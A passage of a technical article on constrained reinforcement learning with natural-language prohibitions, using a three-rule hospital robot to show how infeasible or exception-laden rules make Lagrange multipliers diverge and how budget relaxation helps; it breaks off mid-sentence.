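# Conflicting, infeasible and exception-laden natural-language prohibitions in constrained reinforcement learning

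## How written prohibitions become constraints, and how they come to clash

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. However, the reward for a task seldom accounts for everything the agent should avoid. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) give the example of a cleaning robot that must not knock over a television, even one that stands on the best path to a clean room.

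Researchers in safe reinforcement learning tend to treat prohibitions as limits separate from the reward, because subtracting a large penalty from the reward for each violation can cause problems. Large penalties can destabilise training, as Yang and colleagues point out, and can produce an agent that does not move. For years, people had to write the limits in mathematics or code. Work that began around 2020 lets them write the limits as sentences, which software then translates.

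People write prohibitions in ordinary language one at a time, with particular situations in mind. Two sensible rules can therefore be impossible to obey together, and a single rule can apply where its writer would have made an exception.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process lists the situations an agent can be in (states), what it can do there (actions), how likely each next state is after each action, and the reward for each step. A policy, written π, gives the probability of every action in every state. The constrained version, for which researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book, adds a cost function $c_i$ and a budget $d_i$ for every rule $i$. The cost function gives a positive number when a state or action breaks the rule, and zero otherwise. The budget is the amount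 of expected cost that the rule allows. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every rule } i,$$

where

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_i(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Here $r_t$, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the reward, state and action at step $t$. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later amounts count for less, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. A set of rules is feasible if at least one policy keeps every cost within its budget. If no policy does, the set is infeasible and the problem as written has no solution.

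Each limit applies to an average, so a policy can stay within budget and still behave badly on particular occasions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that limits on expected cost cannot certify any individual action. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated cars with a cost budget of 25 per episode (one complete run of the task) and counted any episode whose cost exceeded 100 as a catastrophe. In their hardest driving setting, agents trained with a common method had catastrophes in 31.6% of test episodes.

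That method, PPO-Lagrangian, trains the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a penalty weight called the Lagrange multiplier. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, λ grows while the policy exceeds the budget, which increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour. When the cost falls below the budget, λ shrinks. In the version that Tetteh and Fleming use, λ cannot go below zero but has no ceiling. This is a serious problem when no policy can meet the budget, because λ then keeps growing.

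### A hospital robot with three rules

A small example shows how that can happen. On each trip, a hospital robot carrying medicine can take route A, which is fast but crosses a wet floor, take route B, which runs through a quiet ward, or wait. The staff have written three rules: R1, "do not cross wet floors"; R2, "do not enter the quiet ward"; and R3, "do not leave medicine undelivered". Breaking a rule has a cost of 1, and each rule has a budget of 0.1, so the staff will tolerate a breach of any given rule on one trip in ten.

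| Choice | Reward | Cost under R1 | Cost under R2 | Cost under R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Route B | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each trip is a single decision, so discounting plays no part. Let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_W$ be the probabilities with which the robot takes route A, takes route B and waits. The expected costs are simply

$$J_{C_1} = p_A, \qquad J_{C_2} = p_B, \qquad J_{C_3} = p_W,$$

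and since the robot must do one of the three things, they always add up to 1. The budgets add up to 0.3. Whatever the policy, the overruns come to at least 0.7 in total. The robot can put them all on one rule or spread them evenly, but no amount of training will remove them.

### From a sentence to a cost function

The example assumed that the costs were given. In a real hospital, a program has to determine whether the patch of floor ahead counts as wet and whether rolling over its edge counts as crossing it. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem, HazardWorld, and an agent to go with it. Crowd workers wrote 984 rules for a grid world with lava, water and grass, and 2,381 for a simulated robot moving among vases, pillars and other obstacles. The researchers then filtered the text by keyword and checked it by hand. Some rules cap the number of visits to a hazard, some set a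 minimum distance from it, and some apply only after a certain event, such as a ban on water once the agent has walked on grass.

The agent uses a neural network, the constraint interpreter, to translate the sentence into a mask and a budget. One part of the interpreter takes the sentence and the 7-by-7 patch of the grid that the agent can see, and produces the mask, a grid of ones and zeros with a one wherever something forbidden lies. Another part takes the sentence alone and predicts the budget, which should be five for a rule that permits five steps on lava. In the first stage of training, an agent moves at random and the interpreter learns from the violations that occur. In the second, the interpreter stays fixed and supplies the costs while another network learns the task. On new tasks, with wording it had not seen before, the agent earned up to 11 times the reward of the comparison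 methods and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8.

The interpreter still had to learn from true violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement by using language models pretrained on large amounts of text. GPT-3.5 condenses the rule into a short statement. A template turns what the agent observes into another sentence, and a smaller language model converts both sentences into vectors. The cosine similarity of the vectors measures how closely the present situation resembles the ban. If it exceeds a threshold (0.4 in the grid world), the cost is 1, and otherwise it is 0. In the grid world, this test caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. On some tasks, the agent trained on these predicted costs broke fewer rules than agents trained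 on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest this may be because the module wrongly flagged risky but permitted moves as violations.

A rule such as "no lava after water" cannot be checked from a single moment, because whether a step onto lava breaks it depends on where the agent has been. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed over 200 rules about whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that make up a run. Some require arithmetic, such as a rule that the agent must not die when it has 20 health points and loses 3 on grass and 2 on lava. Their system, TTCT, encodes the trajectory so far with one network and the rule with another, and learns to give a trajectory an encoding close to those of the rules it breaks. Another component assigns smaller costs to earlier steps that led towards the violation.

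The early warning greatly reduced violations. In the grid world, PPO-Lagrangian broke its rule in 28% of episodes with TTCT's predicted costs, compared with 61% with a correct, hand-written cost function, for almost the same reward. The hand-written cost arrived only at the violation, when the episode was already over, so it gave the agent little information about what had gone wrong earlier.

Newer systems have replaced these but keep much of their design. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, extend the approach to several agents in a shared environment. Their system, SMALL, also condenses the rule and compares it with a description of the scene, but it then prompts a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, for a yes-or-no answer on whether the agent has broken the rule. The cost is positive only if the answer is yes,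 and it increases with the similarity between the rule and the description. In a navigation task with two simulated robots, SMALL cut the average cost from 22.4 to 5.8, while the reward fell from 12.5 to 11.6. When Wang and colleagues removed the yes-or-no answer, the cost fell slightly further, to 4.8, but the reward dropped to 5.1 because the agents became too cautious to do much. SMALL offers no formal guarantee of safety, and some violations always remained in the experiments.

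The language-model versions above all receive tidy descriptions of the scene. Recognising violations from camera images is harder. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) showed eleven vision-language models pictures of a robot arm and asked whether it had disturbed an object that a rule protected. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the violations. To train their own system, the researchers used exact distances from the simulator instead. A hospital that installed the three-rule robot would face this recognition problem before it faced the conflict between the rules.

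### How many rules at a time

The systems from before 2025 could hardly run into conflicts in training, because each episode came with only one rule. Yang and colleagues drew it from their pool, Lou and colleagues from a list of 20, and Dong and colleagues from their larger collection. Yang and colleagues did test several rules at once after training by adding the masks together, and their agent again did better than the comparison methods. But adding masks can only enlarge the forbidden area. HazardWorld's rules forbid touching or approaching things, so an agent can obey any number of them by standing still on safe ground. The test included no rule like R3, which forbids standing still.

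SMALL also starts each episode with one instruction, but the instruction can contain several prohibitions. In Wang and colleagues' explanatory example, an instruction to reach a target without collisions and without touching certain circles becomes two prohibitions, on collisions and on the blue hazard zone. Both count toward one cost, with one budget and one multiplier. (For the driving tasks, they took four rules from the UK Highway Code and reported results for each separately.) When rules conflict, combining them in one cost can stop the penalty from influencing the robot's choices. Suppose the hospital put R1, R2 and R3 into one instruction with a cost of 1 for breaking any part of it. Every choice would then cost 1. The penalty would be the same for all policies, whatever the size of λ, so the robot would follow the reward and cross the wet floor on every trip. With separate costs,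 the hospital could at least see which rule the robot was breaking.

A system from the second half of 2026, by Tabbara and colleagues, goes further towards handling several rules at once. It is a safety filter, a program that monitors the actions another controller proposes and replaces those that look dangerous. It accepts a text such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle", with one or two objects to protect in each episode. For comparison, the researchers also trained a separate filter for each object. If two filters rejected the same action, the one with the lower safety value chose the replacement. In effect, this gives priority to the rule in most immediate danger of being broken. It is a sensible engineering choice and also a way to resolve conflicts between rules, though the paper does not present it as one.

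*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) fine-tunes a driving model using a set of encoded traffic rules. The compliance reward counts only the rules that apply in the current situation, and another term penalises departures from what expert drivers did. Unlike in a constrained MDP, the rules are part of the reward and have no separate budgets. Checking which rules apply removes one source of false conflicts, such as a motorway-exit rule interfering at a pedestrian crossing, but it does not resolve conflicts between rules that both apply.

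### Five ways for rules to fail

A cost that stays above its budget, or an agent that stops moving, may have any of several quite different causes.

The simplest clash is a contradiction in the wording. Some of the relational rules of Dong and colleagues keep the agent at a distance from an object, and others stop it from straying too far. No agent in any environment can obey both "keep a distance of at least 0.3 from the hazard" and "stay within 0.2 of the hazard", so at least one of the two costs is positive at every step. A careful reader can find the contradiction without knowing anything about the robot or the building, and so can a logic program if someone has translated the sentences correctly.

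R1, R2 and R3 clash because the building has only two routes, one wet and the other through the ward. The rules' wording is not contradictory, and a third corridor would end the conflict without a change to any rule. Comparing the rules two at a time would not reveal the conflict, because every pair is feasible. The robot can always take route A without R1, take route B without R2, or wait without R3. Checking for the conflict therefore requires the text of all three rules and a model of the world that includes the floor plan.

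Other rules are compatible most of the time and clash only from certain states, or after bad luck. Suppose the floor on route A is wet on only a fraction $q$ of trips, and the robot can see when it is. When the floor is dry, route A breaks no rules. When it is wet, the three costs again add up to 1, so over all trips they add up to at least $q$. The rules are then feasible whenever $q$ is at most 0.3, because the robot can split the unavoidable breaches among the three budgets. If $q$ is 0.1 or less, the robot can even cross the floor every time it is wet and stay within the budget for R1, which may surprise a manager who meant "almost never cross a wet floor". The average hides the fact that the robot cannot obey all three rules on any trip when the floor is wet.

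Control theory can describe such states exactly. Tabbara and colleagues define the backward reachable set for a given failure as the states from which the system will fail under any policy. With two rules, a state can be outside the set for each rule alone but inside the set for the pair. For example, a robot sliding towards a fork with lava on the left and water on the right can still avoid either hazard, but not both. A separate filter for each hazard would find an action that avoids that hazard but breaks the other rule. The robot can obey both rules only by acting before the slide, which requires it to have learned about the two rules together.

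Rules can also be feasible and still block the task. Such rules do not strictly conflict, because a policy can obey all of them, but that policy achieves little or nothing. Without R3, and with the other two budgets set to zero, the robot's best policy is to wait forever. An order like R3 is the natural response to a robot that does not move, but adding it here makes the set of rules infeasible.

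Many agents in these experiments look safe because they do less. On the hardest driving setting of Tetteh and Fleming, rewarding agents for scenes that matched written descriptions of good driving cut catastrophes from 31.6% to 19.4% of episodes, but episodes with no cost and hardly any return rose from 5.2% to 28.6%. On their race track, no policy completed even one stage, and costs were lower largely because the agents covered less distance. In the table-wiping task of Tabbara and colleagues, the unfiltered arm wiped 62% of the dirt and hit a protected object in 84% of episodes. With the general filter and full knowledge of the scene, it hit one in 48% of episodes and wiped less than 9% of the dirt. Some of that loss must come from errors in the learned filter, since the arm kept hitting objects even while the filter obstructed its work. A low cost alone cannot show whether the rules left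 room for the task. Lou and colleagues avoided that doubt in one of their grid layouts, a field of lava with a single winding safe path, where a good policy certainly exists.

The remaining problem arises when a rule's exception is left out of the cost function. Wang and colleagues mention "keep left unless overtaking" as a typical traffic rule. A cost function built from "keep left" alone would penalize every legitimate overtaking manoeuvre. Even the full rule omits other exceptions, such as a fallen tree or a police officer waving traffic to the right. Most human drivers would not consider moving right in these cases a violation, but a program that has only the written rule may well classify it as one.

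Exceptions can also disappear in translation. *SafeAuto* (2025), which turns traffic rules into formal logic for driving software, prompts a language model to extract obligations and bans but ignore conditional permissions, those with "may". It would therefore drop a provision that drivers may cross a line to pass an obstruction, but keep a ban on crossing the line. SMALL prompts its language model for one clear sentence without "extraneous modifiers". Such a summary might lose an "unless" clause, and the experiments by Wang and colleagues do not isolate that loss because they remove whole components of the system.

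A missing exception can look like any of the other problems. If a car must keep left and is stuck behind a parked van, it can't complete its task, and if another rule forbids it to obstruct traffic, the two rules conflict. The hospital robot may be in the same position. The nurse who wrote R2 may have been thinking of visitors and trolleys, and might gladly let a silent robot through with urgent medicine. In that case route B breaks no rule and the three rules are feasible. But the nurse may also have meant exactly what R2 says, and the cost table is the same in both cases.

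## What training does when no policy obeys every rule

A training algorithm receives only the costs and the budgets, so it cannot account for any exception the nurse would have made. It searches for a policy that meets every limit at once. If no such policy exists, the usual algorithm keeps raising the penalties without reporting an error, and the robot's final behavior depends on settings that nobody chose with the rules about wet floors and quiet wards in mind.

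### Turning limits into penalties

The standard method combines the reward and the limits in a single quantity, the Lagrangian. For several rules, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

Each bracket is a rule's overrun, which is positive when the policy exceeds the budget and negative when it is under budget. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the multipliers that make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds any budget, the opponent can push $L$ down without limit by raising that rule's multiplier. If the policy meets every budget, the lowest $L the opponent can reach is the reward. So the policy that does best against this opponent is the highest-reward policy that obeys every rule,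 provided there is one.

Training plays both sides in turn. It improves the policy for the current multipliers and then moves the multipliers the opponent's way. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda_i$ is minus the overrun, so a downhill step of size η gives

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i)\big).$$

The maximum keeps the multiplier from going negative, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. Engineers still use this update almost unchanged. *Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it after each batch of completed episodes, with one multiplier for each limit.

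With this method, nobody has to guess the penalties. Roy and colleagues, who worked on video game characters, required an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and almost never running out of energy. They first tried fixed penalties, testing seven values for each rule. With two of the rules, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both and did the task well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

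### When finite penalties are enough

Slater's condition, also known as strict feasibility, holds when a single policy stays below every budget by at least some margin ξ greater than zero. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which deals with several limits at once, requires one policy with slack in all of them, not a separate policy for each. The hospital robot fails this condition because, although for each of its three rules there is some choice that does not break it, no policy has slack under all three.

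If the condition holds, there are finite multipliers $\lambda^*$ at which the highest attainable value of $L$ equals $J^*$, the best reward that any rule-abiding policy can earn. Their size also has a ceiling. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove this for one limit, and the argument carries over to several. Call the policy with slack $\bar\pi$. Since $J^*$ is the highest value of $L$ at $\lambda^*$, it is at least as high as the value for $\bar\pi$:

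$$J^* \;\ge\; J_R(\bar\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i^*\big(J_{C_i}(\bar\pi) - d_i\big) \;\ge\; J_R(\bar\pi) + \xi \sum_i \lambda_i^*.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\sum_i \lambda_i^* \;\le\; \frac{J^* - J_R(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

Suppose the hospital raises all three budgets to 0.4. A robot that splits its time equally between route A, route B and waiting has a cost of 1/3 under every rule, so its slack is 1/15, and its average reward is 6. The best permitted policy takes each route on 40% of trips and waits on the rest, for an average reward of 7.2. The bound on the sum of the multipliers is the reward gap of 1.2 divided by the slack of 1/15, which is 18. The actual multipliers are 10 for R1, 8 for R2 and 0 for R3, so their sum equals the bound.

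Ding and colleagues call Slater's condition mild because people usually know some strictly feasible policy in advance. For a set of prohibitions, that policy is typically to do nothing. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) proves that training ends at a permitted policy, assuming that gradient descent on the cost can always reach one. Its example is a robot with a limit on motor torque, which can always comply by applying none. The hospital robot can't comply by doing nothing, because R3 rules that out.

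### Three rules and no finite penalties

With the budgets back at 0.1, this example assumes for simplicity that training finds the best policy afresh after every update. The robot compares $10 - \lambda_1$ for route A, $8 - \lambda_2$ for route B and $-\lambda_3$ for waiting, and takes the option with the highest value. The rule it breaks is then over budget by 0.9, and the other two are each under budget by 0.1. The sum of the multipliers therefore grows by $0.9\eta - 0.1\eta - 0.1\eta = 0.7\eta$ with each update, where 0.7 is the total overrun that no policy can remove. The sum grows slightly faster while one of the multipliers is at zero and cannot fall.

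With η set to 1 and all multipliers starting at zero, the robot takes route A for the first three updates, until $\lambda_1$ reaches 2.7. It then alternates between the two routes while both penalties climb. After about two dozen updates neither route is worth more than waiting, and R3's multiplier starts to rise too. From then on the robot cycles through route A, route B and waiting. By the thousandth update the multipliers add up to about 700.

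Over the long run, the robot makes each choice a third of the time. The penalised values of the three choices have to fall at the same pace, because the robot would abandon any choice whose value fell faster than the others. They fall at the same pace only if the overruns are equal, and because the budgets are equal, the robot must then make each choice equally often. The rewards affect only the gaps between the multipliers, so $\lambda_1$ stays about 10 above $\lambda_3$, and $\lambda_2$ stays about 8 above $\lambda_3$. If the reward for route A were 1,000 instead of 10, the robot would take longer to reach the cycle but would then behave in the same way.

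The even split is also only an average over training. At any given update, the robot would choose the same option on every trip, so the behaviour that the hospital installs depends on when training stops. Even for feasible rules, some guarantees cover only averages. Ding and colleagues show that, for their algorithm, the average loss of reward and the average violation over $T$ updates shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy itself converges to a permitted one, but they assume that gradient descent can always reach such a policy, which is false when the rules are infeasible.

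In this example, the penalties do not grow as the rules approach impossibility, so they give no warning. For any common budget between 1/2 and 1/3, multipliers of 10, 8 and 0 are enough. Below 1/3 no finite values work, because raising all three multipliers by the same amount always lowers the best attainable $L$ further. With budgets of 0.33, the sum of the multipliers would grow by only 0.01η per update, which an engineer watching the curve could easily mistake for convergence.

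Roy and colleagues produced the divergence on purpose. They trained an agent under an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with a feasible rule for the last 2.5 million. Under the impossible rule, the multiplier kept rising, the critic (the network that estimates future rewards and costs) made ever larger errors, and the agent's performance collapsed. A very large multiplier causes very large changes to the policy at each update, so the damage spreads to everything else the agent has learned. They meant the impossible rule to stand in for a feasible one that takes a long time to learn. During training, the multiplier climbs in the same way in both cases.

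### Why prohibitions alone usually lead to inaction

If the hospital drops R3, waiting obeys both remaining rules and the divergence disappears. With zero budgets for R1 and R2, the robot never moves. Multipliers of 10 and 8 make the two routes worth no more than waiting, and higher multipliers make them worth less. Slater's condition fails because no policy can have a cost below zero, but finite multipliers still exist. Overruns are never negative, so the multipliers can never fall, and each accidental trip across the wet floor during exploration permanently raises $\lambda_1$ a little.

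Budgets of 0.1 raise the average reward only slightly, to 1.8, compared with 10 for a robot that ignores the rules. The best policy takes route A on 10% of trips, takes route B on another 10%, and waits on the remaining 80%. The multipliers are again 10 and 8.

The robot's behaviour is very sensitive to these values. If an engineer fixed $\lambda_1$ at 9.9 and $\lambda_2$ at 8, route A would be worth 0.1 after the penalty and the robot would take it every time. With $\lambda_1$ at 10.1, the robot would never take it. No fixed penalty on each breach makes crossing on exactly one trip in ten the uniquely best behaviour, so training has to keep adjusting the multiplier around the right value.

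Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar sensitivity in simulated robots. They trained agents on eight benchmark tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. The best multiplier depended on both the task and the cost limit, and results varied a lot between seeds. Even the multiplier they selected for a given limit could leave the average cost far from that limit. With a limit of 25, the average cost was 28.05 on a box-pushing task and 4.75 on a task that involves driving in a circle.

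The same experiments show how much a tight budget can reduce performance. The first two rows below give results for the plain multiplier update in two navigation tasks, one with goals to reach and one with buttons to press. The last two rows are for a modified update called PID, which the section on remedies explains.

| Task and update | Return, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 | Return, limit 10 | Cost, limit 10 |
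|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, plain | 22.83 | 25.52 | 6.62 | 9.06 |
| Buttons, plain | 5.59 | 26.73 | 0.47 | 7.78 |
| Goals, PID | 24.73 | 30.84 | 22.34 | 27.47 |
| Buttons, PID | 5.41 | 24.85 | 3.83 | 15.56 |

With the plain update and the tighter limit, the button-pressing robot lost over 90% of its return. It still incurred a cost of 7.78, so it must have been moving.

Simulated robots came closer to a literal standstill in an experiment by Tessler and colleagues, which aimed to keep average motor torque below 25% of the maximum. Without a penalty, a swimming robot used 30.4% and earned a reward of 94.4. With a fixed penalty weight of 100, it used 2.4% and earned 11.7. With a learned multiplier, it stayed within the limit at 24% and earned 72.7. Even a small fixed weight can sharply reduce reward. A weight of 0.1 cut the reward of a running robot, the half-cheetah, from 2,989.5 to −0.4,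 although it nearly doubled the reward of a humanoid. These results support Yang and colleagues' warning about agents that do not move.

Roy and colleagues found that an agent can also settle into inaction when a policy exists that obeys every rule and completes the task. Their agent could learn the navigation task under any one of five rules, but when they imposed all five together, it obeyed every rule and failed the task entirely, which they describe as settling on "trivial behavior". They found a policy that did both by adding a requirement that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agent had been stuck because any small change to its safe behavior broke a rule before it earned a reward, and the new requirement pushed training through those worse policies.

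An agent can therefore be idle because it failed to learn, as in the game, or because waiting is the best permitted behaviour, as it is for the hospital robot with only R1 and R2. No improvement in training would make that robot deliver the medicine more often within the budgets.

Like R3, the success requirement in that experiment makes inaction a violation. This is useful when some policy can satisfy every rule, but it drives the multipliers up when none can. A manager who sees an idle robot and adds "deliver on 99% of trips" may therefore replace idleness with unstable training. Without such a requirement, prohibitions cause divergence only when doing nothing also breaks a rule.

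### States with no safe continuation

A car can already be moving too fast for any policy to obey a rule against collisions. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of emergency braking, with a car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead and the car can only brake, no policy will avoid a collision, but braking is still better than coasting.

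Ma and colleagues replace the single limit on average cost with a limit for every starting state. Each state then needs its own multiplier, and because there can be infinitely many states, a neural network computes the multiplier from the state. They prove that a state's multiplier tends to infinity if no policy starting there is safe. As in the hospital example, the overrun is positive under every policy, so every update raises the multiplier. The multiplier is zero in states where the rule does not restrict the agent and settles at a finite value in states on the edge of safety. The network's output therefore shows roughly where the rules can be obeyed, although in practice someone must choose a threshold above which a multiplier is treated as infinite.

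The map would have been useful if the hospital floor were wet on only some trips. If it is wet on 20% of trips, the rules are feasible on average, so ordinary multipliers converge and don't reveal the conflict. With separate limits for each state, the multipliers for a dry floor stay at zero and those for a wet floor grow without bound. Using separate limits is less stable, but it identifies the trips on which the staff's instructions cannot all be followed.

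A multiplier that is still rising early in training is weak evidence that the rules themselves are at fault. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent may reach a state with no permitted way forward because the policy is poorly trained or because the constraint used in training doesn't look far enough ahead. In the paper's braking example, a policy trained for 50 steps drove into a dead end, but the same policy avoided it after 10,000 steps.

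### Steadier training with the conflict left in place

Multipliers oscillate even when the rules are feasible, and most of the engineering work has gone into that problem. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain it using control theory in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The plain update adds up past overruns, so the multiplier keeps rising until the cost comes down to the budget. The multiplier is then at its highest and drives the cost well below the budget. It then falls for too long, and the cost exceeds the budget again.

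Their remedy borrows the PID controller, a standard device in industrial machinery, and computes the multiplier as

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here Δ is the current overrun, $I$ is the running total of overruns, ∂ is the latest increase in cost, and the three $K$s are weights that the engineer chooses. The Δ term makes the penalty respond at once, and the ∂ term raises it before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues also divide the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$ to keep a large multiplier from causing huge changes to the policy. On simulated robots, the new update damped the swings and reduced violations during training.

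Later comparisons were less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from the plain update, even after considerable tuning. Spoor and colleagues found that neither update was consistently better, though they tried only one setting of the PID weights and left out the ∂ term. In their table above, on the goal task with a tight limit of 10, the plain update stayed within the limit but lost most of the return, while PID kept the return but exceeded the limit almost threefold. Comparing only returns or only costs would therefore give a misleading picture of both updates.

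None of this helps when the rules are infeasible. The running total $I$ still grows as long as the overruns add up to more than zero, and the multipliers grow with it. Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ keeps the steps small, but the reward's share of the objective shrinks towards zero.

A more direct solution is to stop the multipliers from growing. Tessler and colleagues allow an upper limit, which Spoor and colleagues set at 100 in their PID runs. Roy and colleagues instead set the weights of the reward and all the rules with a softmax, a function that converts any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. When they repeated the experiment with the impossible rule, the multiplier and the critic's errors stayed bounded. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace learned multipliers with a fixed penalty on each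 overrun. They prove that this gives the same answer as the original problem if the penalty is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. Infeasible rules have no such multiplier, so the guarantee does not apply to them, although the method still returns a policy.

Networks that output a multiplier for each state can be unstable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the way neural networks generalise. A penalty that overshoots in one state spreads to similar states, including safe ones near a hazard, and the network can forget penalties for dangerous states that the agent no longer visits. Their method adds a second penalty, proportional to the square of the overrun, which takes effect immediately. It also computes a target value for each multiplier and trains the network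 to match it. In their experiments, this improved both safety and return. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) recounts an earlier result that a network that is too small enforces averages of the constraints instead of each one. This would bring back the problem that separate multipliers were supposed to solve.

The convergence proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes that an optimal multiplier function exists and shows that every update brings the learned function closer to it. In a state where no policy is safe, no optimal multiplier exists, and each new target is higher than the last.

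If every multiplier in the hospital example is capped at 100, R1's reaches the cap first because it exceeds the others by the extra reward of route A. The penalty for crossing the wet floor then stops rising, while the penalties for R2 and R3 keep rising until the robot stays within their budgets. The robot ends up crossing the wet floor in 80% of trips. The fixed penalty of Sun and colleagues, set at 100, produces the same split. With the softmax, the three choices settle at a third each, as they do without a cap, and the weight of the reward goes to zero.

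For numerical convenience, the deep-space controller divides each rule's overrun by a scale factor before updating that rule's multiplier. The paper notes that this leaves the limits unchanged, and it need not change the final policy if all the rules can be satisfied together. When they can't, the overruns settle in proportion to the scale factors, so the choice of factors affects how far the policy exceeds each limit. If the factor for R3 were five times the others, R3's overrun would be 0.5 out of a total of 0.7, and R1 and R2 would each have an overrun of 0.1.

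| Treatment of the same three rules, each with a budget of 0.1 | Route A | Route B | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined cost | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate multipliers without a cap | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Separate multipliers, each capped at 100 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Separate multipliers without a cap, R3 scaled by five | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The percentages for separate multipliers are averages over a long training run. The staff's sentences, the building and the rewards are the same in every row. An engineer who changed R3's scale factor to make training smoother would nearly double the share of trips that fail to deliver the medicine, and the written rules would not show the change.

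## Relaxing the limits by the smallest amount

Under any policy, the hospital's robot will exceed its budgets by at least 0.7 in total. So far, the penalty settings have determined how much it exceeds each budget. The staff could instead raise the budgets by the smallest amount that lets some policy meet them all.

The best argument for relaxing the limits is that the budgets were guesses. "Do not cross wet floors" contains no number, so a designer who turns it into "on no more than one trip in ten" could as easily have chosen one in eight. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers often do not know in advance what level of safety or user satisfaction to require, and often cannot check whether any policy would meet the levels they choose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also treats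 the threshold as unknown, along with the cost function, and infers both from preferences. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) deals with thresholds that the agent can only estimate.

If the budgets are only guesses, an infeasible set of rules is a good reason to revise those budgets rather than abandon a whole rule or let the penalties grow forever. Relaxed budgets keep every rule in force to some degree, and they give the staff a figure for each rule that they can inspect and reject.

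### Putting a price on relaxation

Ding and colleagues let training choose the policy and the budgets together. With the rules written as limits on cost, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi,\; \xi \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - h(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i + \xi_i \ \text{ for every rule } i.$$

The relaxation $\xi_i$ is the extra budget for rule $i$, and $h(\xi)$ is the price of the relaxations in units of reward, which the designer sets. (The paper writes its rules as minimum levels of a benefit, so its relaxations are negative numbers.)

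Each further unit of budget brings the robot less reward than the one before, because the robot uses the first units for the breaches that gain the most reward. If $h$ is strictly convex, as a sum of squares is, each further unit also adds a larger penalty than the one before. At some point the marginal penalty equals the marginal gain in reward, and relaxing any further would add more penalty than reward. Ding and colleagues call this point the resilient equilibrium. They prove that it exists, and that there is only one if $h$ is strictly convex. A rule's Lagrange multiplier equals the marginal gain in reward, so training does not have to measure that gain separately.

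Relaxing the limits also stops the multipliers from diverging. Since the relaxation can be as large as necessary, some policy always stays strictly below the relaxed budgets. Slater's condition therefore holds for the relaxed problem even when the original rules are infeasible, and finite multipliers exist. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses the same property in fine-tuning language models, where relaxation guarantees that a problem with limits on individual training examples has a solution.

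Suppose the hospital sets the price at 30 times the sum of the squared excesses over budget. The marginal price of relaxing rule $i$ is then $60\xi_i$, and this is also the rule's multiplier. The robot will mix all three choices only if they are worth the same after penalties, so

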